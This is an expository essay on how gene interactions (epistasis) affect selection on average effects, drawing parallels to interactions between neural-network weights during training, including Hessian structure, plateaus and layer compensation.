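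## Why does selection on average effects work when genes interact?

Parity problems and evenly balanced matching loci are extreme cases, because every average effect in them is zero. Genes in living organisms also interact, yet selection on their average effects works very well. Barton (2016, *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*) notes that artificial selection can move a trait's average far outside its original range within a few tens of generations.

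Selection on average effects works partly because these effects often account for most of the genetic variation, even when genes interact. Average effects also change as a population evolves, so selection can later act on interactions that it could not act on at first.

### Two meanings of epistasis

Geneticists use "epistasis" in two senses. Functional epistasis is the dependence of one gene's effect on another gene, which Hansen (2013) describes as independent of the variation in any population. Statistical epistasis is the genetic variation in a particular population that remains after a regression on the genes that vary there has accounted for average effects and dominance.

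In a kennel where every Labrador has two working copies of the gene that lets dark pigment into the coat, only the other coat-colour gene varies. The two genes therefore show no statistical epistasis, even though they still work together as they do in other Labradors.

The two-locus fitness example makes the difference measurable. A and B each lower fitness by 0.1 on their own, and having both adds 0.4 to the sum of those effects. Paixão and Barton (2016), in *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, split the variance of such a trait into two parts. If A and B occur independently with frequencies p and q, the parts are

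additive variance = p(1 − p)(0.4q − 0.1)² + q(1 − q)(0.4p − 0.1)²

interaction variance = 0.4² × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

Each term in the additive variance is the variance of an allele's count multiplied by the square of its average effect. When both alleles have a frequency of 0.5, both average effects are 0.1. The additive variance is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005 and the interaction variance is 0.16 × 0.0625 = 0.01, so a third of the total is additive. When both frequencies are 0.9, the average effects are 0.26. The additive variance is then 0.0122 and the interaction variance is 0.0013, so about 90% of the total is additive.

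| Frequency of A and of B | Average effect of each | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.096 | 0.00018 | 0.00002 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.0056 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.0122 | 0.0013 | 90% |

The genes work identically in all four populations. Average effects account for about nine-tenths of the variance at frequencies of both 0.01 and 0.9, but their signs are reversed between the two. When the additive share is large, average effects describe that population well, but they can still change as the population changes.

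### Why so much variance is additive

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, conclude that additive variance typically makes up over half of a trait's genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. Some of their evidence comes from twins. Identical twins have the same genotype, so they share the effects of every interaction. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance but only a quarter of the variance from dominance or from interactions between pairs of loci. If all the genetic variance were additive and a shared upbringing made no difference, the correlation between identical twins would be twice the correlation between fraternal twins. Interactions would raise that ratio above two.

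Hill and colleagues averaged the results for 86 traits from Australian twin studies. The correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of exactly two.

But a shared upbringing lowers the ratio and could hide the effect of interactions. For example, pairwise interactions that accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in a trait would go unnoticed if shared upbringing accounted for 10 per cent. Hill and colleagues think this cancellation is possible but unlikely. They also have evidence that does not involve twins, including an estimate that about 80 per cent of the genetic variance in fruit flies' bristle number is additive.

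Their explanation is that most alleles are either rare or nearly universal. New mutations start out rare, and most disappear before they become common. If an allele makes up 1 per cent of the copies at its locus, random mating gives 98.01 per cent of individuals no copies, 1.98 per cent one copy and 0.01 per cent two. A straight line can fit the first two groups exactly, so even strong dominance adds very little variation that the line doesn't capture. Similarly, if B is rare, nearly every carrier of A lacks B, so A has the same effect in almost all of them.

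Hill and colleagues applied this reasoning to a version of the matching loci with two copies of each gene. The additive share is again zero when every allele has a frequency of 50 per cent, but rises to 43 per cent at frequencies of 30 per cent and to 88 per cent at frequencies of 10 per cent. The overall share is 92 per cent with the spread of frequencies expected from mutation and chance in a population of 1,000.

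Some forms of interaction do not fit this pattern. For example, if any one of 100 loci is enough to produce a trait, almost none of the variance is additive. Hill and colleagues argue that siblings would hardly resemble each other in such traits, contrary to what breeders observe.

Hill and colleagues' explanation also predicts more non-additive variance where intermediate allele frequencies are common, as in the offspring of crosses between inbred lines. In maize, the additive share averaged 50 per cent in such crosses and 57 per cent in ordinary outbred populations. They judged this difference too small to show whether the explanation is right.

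### What the additive share cannot reveal

*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) argues against treating a large additive share of the variance as evidence that interactions are unimportant. Least squares assigns average effects as much of the variance as a straight line can capture, and only the remainder counts as dominance or epistasis. The paper shows that a regression can instead assign dominance as much of the variance as it can capture.

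The share of genetic variance that a regression captures does not show how a gene works. If each copy of an allele adds exactly 1 to a trait and the allele has a frequency of 50 per cent, a regression that treats one copy and two copies as equivalent, as if the allele were completely dominant, still captures two-thirds of the genetic variance. If the allele really is completely dominant, the usual regression on the number of copies also captures two-thirds.

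Huang and Mackay repeated the exercise with data on human height. One analysis treated the rarer allele at each locus as recessive, and another paired loci at random as if each pair interacted. Both assigned more of the variation in height to genes than the usual additive analysis did. By the logic Huang and Mackay criticise, these results would show that additive gene action is unimportant.

Hill and colleagues' theory is compatible with this result, since they also argue that interacting genes can produce mostly additive variance. The usual regression still has an advantage for studying selection, because parents pass on alleles, not whole genotypes, so the additive variance determines how fast selection changes a trait in the short term. Huang and Mackay accept this. But the additive variance in one generation may be a poor guide to the response to selection over hundreds of generations.

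### When chance outweighs selection

Paixão and Barton asked how far selection can raise the mean of a trait using only the variation already in a population. Their model includes recombination but not new mutations or dominance. They also assume that gene interactions are symmetrical overall, meaning that the interactions do not consistently strengthen or weaken the effects of alleles that raise the trait.

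They first consider alleles whose frequencies depend more on random drift than on selection. If β measures how steeply relative fitness rises with the trait, the mean increases by β times the additive variance in each generation. Drift gradually removes that variance as some alleles disappear and others become fixed, meaning that every individual carries them. In a haploid population, with one copy of each gene, a fraction 1/Nₑ of the variance disappears each generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, or the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Without interactions, adding up the shrinking responses gives

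total response = Nₑ × first-generation response.

Diploid organisms have two copies of each gene and lose variance half as fast, so the multiple is 2Nₑ. The geneticist Alan Robertson derived this result in 1960.

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs in mice* estimates an effective population size of 46, which makes 2Nₑ about 90. The mice's shinbones were still lengthening after 17 generations of selection, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation.

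Interactions add a second source of response. Drift changes the frequencies of an allele's partners, so an allele that had no average effect at first can acquire one. If F is the fraction of the original variance at each locus that drift has removed, the additive variance becomes

V_A(F) = (1 − F)(V_A + 2F V_AA + 3F² V_AAA + …),

where the terms on the right are the initial variances due to single alleles, pairs, triples and so on. The contribution from pairs starts at zero, peaks at half of V_AA when F is 1/2, and then shrinks to zero. Summed over all generations, each component contributes about Nₑβ times its initial size. The total response in a haploid population is therefore Nₑβ times the whole initial genetic variance, however much of it comes from interactions.

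For example, two haploid populations might both have Nₑ = 100, β = 0.1 and an initial genetic variance of 1. In the first, all the variance is additive. In the second, a third is additive and the rest comes from interactions between pairs of genes. These are the same proportions as in the fitness example with both frequencies at 0.5, but here the variance is spread over many loci.

| Generations of selection | Rise in the mean, all additive | Rise in the mean, one-third additive |
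|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 |

The interacting population initially responds a third as fast but reaches the same limit. Its total response is about 300 times its first-generation response, so Robertson's multiple of 100 would underestimate the total by two-thirds.

In diploids, the variance from pairs counts twice towards the total response and the variance from triples counts four times. Two diploid populations with these proportions would therefore reach different limits, and the interacting population would gain 5/3 as much as the other. Barton doubts that interactions usually add this much, because rare alleles contribute very little interaction variance.

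Breeding simulations show a similar delay. In *Family-based selection*, gene interactions slowed the response to selection, but populations with and without them reached similar levels after 100 generations. *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture for the simulation of breeding schemes* used neural networks to turn simulated genotypes into traits. With the most complex network, the response was slow at first, but by generation 40 the cumulative gain had overtaken the gain with a moderately complex network.

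The formula requires selection to have little effect on the variances, even while it greatly changes the mean. This is possible because very many genotypes can produce the same trait value, so selection on the trait changes each allele's frequency only slightly. Barton simulated 100 haploid organisms with 3,000 loci and strong interactions between random pairs of loci. Over 100 generations, selection raised the mean by about 11 of its original genetic standard deviations. The additive variance ended only 25 per cent lower than in populations without selection.

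### When selection outweighs chance

In a very large population, the outcome of selection depends mainly on whether alleles switch between harmful and beneficial as the alleles they interact with become more or less common. Paixão and Barton show that unbiased interactions can increase the total response to selection only if some initially harmful alleles become beneficial.

Suppose alleles A and B, at different loci, each start at a frequency of 50 per cent with an average effect on fitness of 0.1. Without an interaction, selection fixes both and raises mean fitness by 0.1. If having both alleles adds an extra e, which may be negative, and the starting average effects are still 0.1, fixing both raises mean fitness by 0.1 + e/4.

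| Size of the interaction | Gain if e is positive | Gain if e is negative | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

When interactions are weak, the positive and negative cases cancel out on average. With e at −0.4, fixing both alleles would bring no gain, but A becomes harmful once B's frequency passes 75 per cent, and vice versa. As soon as chance puts one allele slightly ahead, selection fixes it and eliminates the other, for a gain of 0.1. Selection on average effects can therefore change direction when the context changes, but not if a breeder keeps using the original average effects.

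*Phenotypic evolution from genetic polymorphisms in a radial network architecture* simulated such a reversal in a network of four growth loci. The alleles came from two lines, one selected for high body weight and the other for low. The central locus always affected weight in the same direction, so selection fixed its high-line allele when favouring heavy animals and its low-line allele when favouring light ones. Fixation there revealed the effects of the other three loci, where the high-line alleles became fixed under selection in either direction.

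Barton concludes that epistasis has only a modest effect on the total response to selection, even when selection is strong. But under strong selection, the initial variances predict the response poorly, because alleles too rare to contribute to them can later spread and determine the outcome. This could matter in nature, since the evidence Barton reviews suggests that most variance in fitness may come from strongly selected alleles.

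A trait can also behave as if genes did not interact, even when interactions affect the underlying alleles. *When can fitness epistasis be ignored in a polygenic trait at equilibrium?* (2026) analyses selection that favours an intermediate trait value. Under weak to moderate selection, a standard formula predicted the trait's genetic variance well, although interactions strongly affected the frequencies of alleles with large effects.

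### Interactions with a consistent direction

The weak-selection formula and the cancellation under strong selection both depend on interactions being unbiased. Barton acknowledges that the response to selection accelerates if alleles consistently strengthen one another's effects, and slows down if they consistently weaken them. Hansen and others have emphasised this kind of bias, and Carter and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. *Estimating directional epistasis* describes their measure as an average of the interactions between pairs of loci, weighted by the additive variance of each locus.

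Consistent interactions can matter greatly in the long run even if they contribute very little to the initial variance. Suppose a haploid population has 20 loci, each with an allele that multiplies a trait by 1.1, and half the population carries each allele. About 98 per cent of the genetic variance is then additive. The initial average effects imply that fixing all 20 alleles would raise the mean by 95 per cent, and losing them all would lower it by 95 per cent. The actual changes are a rise of 154 per cent and a fall of 62 per cent.

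Researchers can look for this asymmetry by selecting one line for high values of a trait and another for low values. Finding it is only suggestive evidence, since other processes can also make the two lines respond unequally.

*Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* found a similar mismatch between variance and response to selection in simulated breeding programmes. Interactions accounted for only about 1 to 3.5 per cent of the genetic variance. But when half the genes interacted, most types of epistasis made selection 4 to 46 per cent less effective, while one type made it 16 per cent more effective.

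It is less clear how often natural interactions have a consistent direction. Barton argues that such a bias needs an explanation, because there is no obvious reason why the interactions between alleles should be related to their separate effects on fitness. Past selection may have created a bias by making organisms robust, so that losing one component does little harm but losing several does a lot.

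### Recent evidence from yeast, flies and wheat

Large experimental populations make interactions easier to detect. Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, crossed eight varied strains of yeast and measured the growth of 9,344 descendants in ten conditions. On galactose, a sugar, growth depended on an interaction among four loci. On galactose and in the presence of cadmium, a toxic metal, alleles at a few loci divided the descendants into groups whose growth had different genetic bases. A single average effect for the whole population can hide these differences. But a cross between eight strains largely excludes the rare alleles that Hill and colleagues consider typical of natural populations, so interactions may account for less of the variance in the wild.

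A 2025 study of fruit flies, *Recombinant inbred line panels inform the genetic architecture and interactions*, found no significant interactions involving loci that contribute to adaptation. Its simulations suggest it had more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting pairs of loci with sign epistasis, in which the direction of an allele's effect depends on the genetic background. It could have missed weaker interactions.

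*Interchromosomal linkage disequilibrium analysis reveals strong indications of sign epistasis in wheat breeding families* looked for alleles on different chromosomes that occurred together unusually often after selection. It found candidates for sign epistasis and rechecked them in 15 other families. Drift can produce similar associations in small families, so the evidence that the alleles interact is indirect.

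In *Interactions between epistasis and pleiotropy in generic models of complex traits*, Brooks, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models of random interactions more directly by measuring the effects of many yeast mutations in different genetic backgrounds and growth conditions. Two of their models fitted some mutations accurately, but only a subset of the mutations behaved in ways the models cover. Treating interactions as random is therefore a useful approximation for some genes, but it isn't yet safe to assume for whole genomes.

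## How strongly do weights interact during training?

Geneticists detect epistasis by comparing the combined effect of two alleles with the sum of their separate effects. A programmer can test two weights the same way, by changing each one alone, then both together, and comparing the joint change in loss with the sum of the separate changes. For small changes, the programmer can instead calculate the interaction from the second derivatives of the loss.

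### The Hessian as a table of interactions

Suppose a training step changes each weight wᵢ by a small amount δᵢ. The loss then changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where gᵢ is the slope for weight i and the last sum includes each pair of weights once. The numbers H form a square table, the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. If it is zero, the effects of the two changes simply add up, at least to this level of approximation. If it is negative, raising both weights lowers the loss by more than the separate effects imply, and if it is positive, by less.

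In the two-weight network from earlier sections, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a training step raises each by 0.15.

| Change | Product of the weights | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.2813 | – |
| Raise one weight | 0.325 | 0.2278 | 0.0534 |
| Raise both weights | 0.4225 | 0.1668 | 0.1145 |

The separate effects add up to 0.1069. The remaining 0.0076, or about 7 per cent of the improvement, comes from the interaction. The Hessian entry for this pair is −0.5, which predicts an interaction of 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.011. The prediction is too high because it leaves out higher-order terms, which matter for a step this large.

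The −0.5 is the sum of two opposite effects. Both weights raise the output, so raising one leaves less error for the other to reduce. This overlap contributes w₁w₂, or +0.25. But the weights also multiply each other, so raising one increases the effect of changing the other. This synergy contributes w₁w₂ − 1, or −0.75.

The Hessian of any network splits into the same two parts. The overlap part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the other comes from the curvature of the network's output as a function of its weights. This second part scales with the remaining error, so it shrinks as the network learns.

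| Value of both weights | Overlap | Synergy | Hessian entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.9999 | −0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A measurement of interactions therefore depends on the stage of training and on which part of the Hessian it includes.

### Small steps and long paths

As with small mutations, the interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects as the step gets smaller. When each weight rises by 0.015, the interaction accounts for about 1 per cent of the improvement.

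Ten such steps still take both weights from 0.5 to 0.65 and reduce the loss by 0.1145. Interactions within the steps now account for less than 1 per cent of that fall, but most of the original interaction now appears as changes in the slopes between steps. Each step recalculates the slope for w₁ using the latest value of w₂. If w₂ rises to 0.65 while w₁ stays at 0.5, the slope for w₁ steepens from −0.375 to −0.439. Likewise, in the two-locus example, the average effect of A rose as B became more common.

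Adding up separate credits over many small steps can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement, even if the weights interact strongly. *LCA* (2019), short for loss change allocation, credits each weight at every step with roughly its slope times its movement. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the layers' largest contributions came at the same moment an average of 9.4 times, compared with 0.4 in a baseline. Interactions between layers could produce this pattern, but so could a batch of examples that happened to help every layer at once.

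### Plateaus in layered linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by one set of weights after another, with no activation function in between. Its output is a linear function of the input but not of the weights. The two-weight network is the smallest example.

If both weights start near zero, neither gets much credit, because the slope for each contains the other as a factor. When both weights are 0.01, both slopes are only about −0.01, although the network's error is almost as large as if it always output zero. In the table below, time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the steps are very small.

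| Time | Each weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

The loss falls by 8 per cent in the first three units of time and by another 83 per cent of its starting value in the next two. Raising only one weight from 0.01 to 1 would lower the loss by about 0.01, while raising both lowers it by 0.50. So 96 per cent of the improvement over the whole of training comes from the interaction between the weights, even though interactions within each small step are negligible.

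More layers make the plateau longer. With three weights in a row, each slope contains the product of two small numbers, and the network takes about 99 units of time, instead of about 5, to get halfway to the right output.

A network with several things to learn can go through several plateaus. For example, a network might have two separate pairs of weights whose correct products are 4 and 1. If all the weights start at 0.01, the first pair gets halfway to its target at time 1.3 and the second at time 4.6. The loss starts at 8.5, levels off near 0.5, and then falls to zero. In larger linear networks, gradient descent from small weights also learns the strongest component of the task first, then the weaker ones in turn.

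These plateaus depend on the training method as well as on the interactions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a recent method that makes all components of a weight matrix's update the same size. Under the idealised method, all components grow at the same speed and training does not stall between them, so the weaker components finish first. In the example, the pair with a target of 1 would take half as long as the pair with a target of 4.

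Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the same stop-and-start pattern in two-layer networks that begin with very small weights, including some nonlinear ones. They call a hidden unit dormant while its weights are near zero and active once they are large enough to affect the output. During a plateau, the error left by the active units hardly changes. A dormant unit's "utility" is its output multiplied by this error, averaged over inputs. Dormant units have almost no effect on the output, so they do not influence one another. Each unit's weights turn towards the direction that gives it the highest utility, and slowly grow.

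When one of these units becomes active, the loss drops. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the error, which changes the utilities of the units that are still dormant. Units therefore interact through the error they share, while the incoming and outgoing weights of a single unit interact by multiplication, as w₁ and w₂ do.

Kunin and colleagues prove that their description matches gradient descent for a simple linear network in which each input has its own pair of weights, as the starting weights shrink to zero. They conjecture that it also matches for fully connected linear networks, and their simulations agree. They also trained a nonlinear network on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third). The network had to reproduce a pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and it learned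 them in that order.

The theory covers only two-layer networks, and in practice the loss often falls smoothly during training. Kunin and colleagues cite work suggesting that many small jumps could add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth loss does not rule out this kind of learning.

### Fixed features and changing features

The same two-weight network can learn with almost no interaction between the weights if it starts from different values. Suppose w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0. The output is again close to zero, but the slope for w₂ is now −10 and the slope for w₁ is 0. With very small steps, training moves w₂ to about 0.1 and w₁ only to 10.0005. Changing w₂ alone would have produced almost all of the improvement.

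Here w₁ acts as a fixed feature, and training only adjusts how much of it to use. The output stays almost linear in the weights throughout training. This is the kernel regime from the discussion of Lande's equation. In the run that started at 0.01, the feature itself grew a hundredfold. Kunin and colleagues describe a range of training behavior, from the plateaus at very small starting weights to the kernel regime at very large ones.

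Weights can still interact in the kernel regime. Two weights that feed the same output correct the same error, so their effects overlap. But the kernel regime removes the synergy that comes from one weight changing the usefulness of another.

### What happens when training ignores interactions between layers

Ordinary gradient descent uses only slopes, but some training methods also use the Hessian or an approximation to it. With these methods, a programmer can test whether interactions between weights matter by leaving some interactions out and seeing how much slower training becomes.

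Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, did this with language models of 45 million and 150 million parameters. Their full Gauss-Newton method treats the model's output as a linear function of the weights near their current values, and the loss as a quadratic function of the output. It then looks for the change in all the weights that minimises this approximate loss. The layerwise version finds the best change for each layer with the other layers held fixed, then combines these changes. Both versions end each step with a line search, which tries moving different distances in the chosen direction.

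| Method | Training steps to reach a loss of 3.25 |
|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 |
| SOAP, an existing method | 292 |

The layerwise method kept 90 per cent of the full method's saving over SOAP, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from interactions within layers. The comparison is imperfect, because the layerwise run used batches of 120 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the other two used 240 million.

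A method can ignore strong interactions between layers and still do well, as the two-weight network shows when each weight is treated as its own layer. If both weights are 0.5, the best value for either one with the other held fixed is 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. Moving both to 2 would make the output four times too large and raise the loss to 4.5. A line search could instead stop a third of the way, where both weights are 1 and the loss is zero. Abreu and colleagues found that their layerwise method also needed smaller step sizes in its line search to stay stable. A single scaling factor fully corrects the two-weight example only because the weights are symmetric.

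The experiment tests overlap between layers but not synergy, because both versions leave out the curvature of the network's output. This omission can reverse the sign of an interaction, as in the two-weight network at 0.5, where the Gauss-Newton entry is +0.25 but the full interaction is negative. Both versions also recalculate their approximation after every step, so changes in one layer still affect later updates to the others. The result therefore shows that training can progress quickly without accounting for overlap between layers within each step, but it does not show that layers learn independently.

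### How large are the interactions?

Researchers often describe the Hessian of a neural network as nearly block-diagonal, meaning that most large entries link weights in the same group. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give one reason in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*. They study networks that sort inputs into C classes. Relative to interactions among a single neuron's weights, interactions between the weights of different neurons in the same layer shrink in proportion to 1/C in the output layer and 1/√C in the hidden layer. For a language model, C is the number of possible next tokens, which can exceed 100,000.

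These proofs cover linear models and networks with one hidden layer, with random starting weights. In experiments, Dong and colleagues also found that training with the usual classification loss gradually erased an initial pattern of interactions between layers. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports similar groups in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In most modules, each group contains the weights leading into one neuron. In the query and key modules, which help select the earlier tokens the model uses, each group belongs to one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens.

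Measurements of interactions between larger blocks seem to conflict. *CommuteProp* (2026), *Layers Matter* (2026) and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) each compare blocks in a different way.

| Study | Model | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CommuteProp* | Language model with 1.5 billion parameters | Individual Hessian entries between and within blocks | The median entry between blocks is 7% of the median within blocks; for the largest entries, the figure is 39% |
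| *Layers Matter* | Image classifiers | The strongest interaction between two blocks and the strongest curvature within each | The ratio exceeds 0.3 however the layers are grouped |
| Granziol and Juarev | Language model with 0.6 billion parameters | A layer's response to changes in all layers and to changes in its own weights | Ignoring the other layers gives an average error of 94% |

A few interactions can be strong even when the median is low, and the second study looks specifically for the strongest. For comparison, the second study's ratio would be 1 for the two-weight network at the end of training. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) also found substantial interactions between layers in a small network with three hidden layers.

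Weak interactions can also add up. Granziol and Juarev changed all the weights in a random direction and calculated how the slopes in each of 28 layers responded. If the effects of different layers are unrelated, an error of 94 per cent means that the other 27 layers together contributed nearly three times as much as the layer's own weights. Unrelated effects partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number. Each of the 27 would then need to contribute about half as much as the layer itself. If each contributed only 7 per cent as much, together they would contribute about 36 per cent. Accumulation therefore explains part of the gap between the two language-model studies. Differences between the models, and a few large entries that a median does not reflect, may explain the rest.

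Granziol and Juarev report an even larger error of 121 per cent for a model trained to write code, but this is weaker evidence of interactions. The total response includes the response to the layer's own weights, so the two should be somewhat similar, but in this model their average similarity was almost exactly zero. Random errors in the two calculations would produce both the near-zero similarity and an error above 100 per cent.

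### Following a change from one layer to another

A Hessian describes interactions between weights at one moment. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, instead followed the effects of interactions through training. Lee used five-layer networks that learned modular addition, 512 for each of two training methods. At various stages, Lee copied a network and altered one layer of the copy slightly over 32 training steps, then trained the copy and the original side by side and compared their other layers.

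Leaving out the first layer, Lee checked whether adjacent layers responded most strongly, layers two apart less, and layers three apart least. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, 30 per cent of the networks showed this pattern early in training and 99.6 per cent showed it late. With the other method, which adds random noise to gradient descent, the figures were 26 and 92 per cent. The pattern also developed in all fourteen AdamW networks that fitted their training examples but never learned to answer new ones.

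Lee also separated the immediate response into the two parts of the Hessian. Synergy, the part from the output's curvature, was about 2 per cent as large as the overlap part with AdamW, and 5 to 16 per cent as large with the noisy method. It was therefore a small part of the interaction at the stages measured. Synergy depends on the remaining error, and the networks fitted their training examples early on, so it could have been more important earlier in training. In the two-weight network, for example, synergy is three times as large as overlap when both weights are 0.5, but about a tenth as large when they are 0.95.

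Overlap is common because every layer responds to the same error. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) shows that when two layers take a gradient step from the same randomly chosen error, they shift the output in similar directions on average. In tests on an image model, 98.6 to 100 per cent of the interactions between adjacent blocks were positive, meaning that the blocks' updates had similar effects on the output. A positive interaction does not show that one block makes another more useful.

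### Damaging or removing parts of a trained network

Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, measured interactions in four trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They damaged one type of layer by storing its weights with less precision, then another type, and then both. They defined the interaction as

damage from both − damage from the first − damage from the second,

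which has the same form as a measure of epistasis. Between attention layers and the layers that process each token separately, the largest interactions involved the value projection, which determines what information an attention head passes on. After damaging the other layers, Yusupov and colleagues recovered more performance by retraining the value projection than by retraining the query or key projections.

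These interactions involve large changes to a finished model rather than the small steps of training. The difference matters for the output projection, which passes the results of attention to the rest of the network. An approximation to the Hessian suggested this layer was relatively unimportant, but reducing its precision along with that of other layers did considerable damage.

Removing a component can give a misleading estimate of its role because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed attention layers from language models while the models recalled facts, and found that another attention layer often then had a larger effect. Suppose a layer normally adds 2 points to the score of the correct next word, and later layers add an extra 1.5 points when it is missing. Removing the layer lowers the score by only 0.5 points, a quarter of its direct contribution.

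*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual attention heads in a model with about a billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. For each head, it focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where that head's direct contribution was largest. Other components partly compensated for many heads in the later layers.

If two heads can fully replace each other, removing either one alone does no harm, but removing both may do a lot. Testing components one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. In the two-weight network at the end of training, setting either weight or both to zero raises the loss by 0.5, so adding the two separate results would count the same loss twice.

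Compensation also affects gradients, because backpropagation includes how later layers respond to a change. If those layers compensate for small changes to a head as well as for its complete removal, the head can have a small gradient even though its direct contribution to the output is large.

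## Does averaging change which solutions are selected?

A network tolerates damage better when its parts can stand in for one another than when each part needs particular partners. A process that credits each part with its average effect across many partners might therefore favour adaptable parts. On this view, Dawkins's rowing coach, who reshuffles the crews daily, would keep rowers who do well in any boat and drop a pair who are unbeatable together but poor apart.

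Some methods do favour such parts, but only if they actually vary a part's partners, which ordinary training does not do. Ordinary training has a different bias, which comes from its step size and the differences between its batches.

### Good mixers

Biologists call an allele's ability to do well with many genetic partners its mixability. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, explain the idea with a table of fitnesses that has one gene's alleles as rows and another's as columns. Without sex, selection picks the largest number in the table. With sex, it favours the rows and columns with the highest averages. For example:

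| | B | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| a | 1.01 | 1.03 |

AB is the fittest combination, but a has a higher average fitness than A (1.02 versus 1.01) when B and b are weighted equally. In a large asexual population that contains all four genotypes, AB takes over.

With free recombination, the outcome depends on the starting frequencies. Suppose half the population carries A and 20 per cent carries B. Carriers of A have an average fitness of 0.986 and carriers of a have 1.026, so A declines. B spreads for a while, but too slowly to reverse A's decline, and the population ends up entirely ab, with a fitness of 1.03. If 40 per cent carry B at the start, A still declines at first, but B spreads fast enough to reverse the decline, and AB takes over.

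Recombination can therefore make a good mixer beat the best combination, but it doesn't always. The question is harder to answer because "mixability" has two definitions. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) uses the plain average over all possible genotypes, which is 1.02 for a and 1.01 for A whatever the population. Chastain and colleagues weight the average by how common each partner is. When loci are independent, this weighted average is the mean fitness of an allele's carriers, so selection favours the allele with the higher weighted average by definition. But it doesn't always favour the allele with the higher plain average, as the second case above shows.

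Vasylenko and colleagues asked whether an allele's success in existing genotypes predicts its success in the rest, since a real population contains only a tiny share of the genotypes that its alleles could form. They simulated 2,000 organisms with one copy of each gene, up to 20 loci, and randomly chosen fitnesses. With 16 loci, about 4 per cent of the 65,536 possible genotypes occurred. When one allele's plain average fitness was about 1 per cent higher than its rival's, selection favoured it in 58 per cent of trials. When the difference was 8 per cent or more and random drift was removed, selection favoured it in at least 98 per cent.

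The simulations support the claim that shuffling makes a small sample of partners representative. But every allele started equally common, which makes the two definitions agree, and each trial lasted one generation. The simulations could not show what happens when partners change in frequency, as B did above. They also covered only new combinations of existing alleles, not partners that arise later by mutation.

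### Selection as a betting rule

Chastain and colleagues connected mixability to the multiplicative weights algorithm, which IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains with football betting. A gambler gives each expert on a panel a share of influence, and after every match multiplies each share by a factor that depends on how good that expert's advice was. Over many matches, the gambler does almost as well as the best expert, without knowing in advance who that will be.

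In the genetic version, each gene corresponds to a gambler and its alleles to the experts. Chastain and colleagues assume weak selection, meaning that every fitness lies between 1 − s and 1 + s for some small s. They write the fitness of a genotype with allele i at one locus and allele j at the other as 1 + sΔᵢⱼ. If yⱼ is the frequency of allele j, the weighted mixability of allele i is

mᵢ = Σ yⱼΔᵢⱼ.

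When the loci are independent, the frequency xᵢ of allele i becomes

xᵢ(1 + smᵢ) / (1 + sm̄)

in the next generation, where m̄ is the population average. This is the multiplicative weights rule with a learning rate of s. In the table above, s is 0.05. With B at 20 per cent, m is −0.28 for A and 0.52 for a, so A falls from 50 to 49 per cent in one generation.

The earlier equation for how selection changes an allele's frequency, written in terms of average effects, gives the same number. *Making the most of potential* notes that one version of multiplicative weights is exactly the replicator equation, a standard description of selection. The equivalence therefore adds no new force to evolution, but it lets biologists use theorems about the algorithm. The dispute is over how much those theorems imply.

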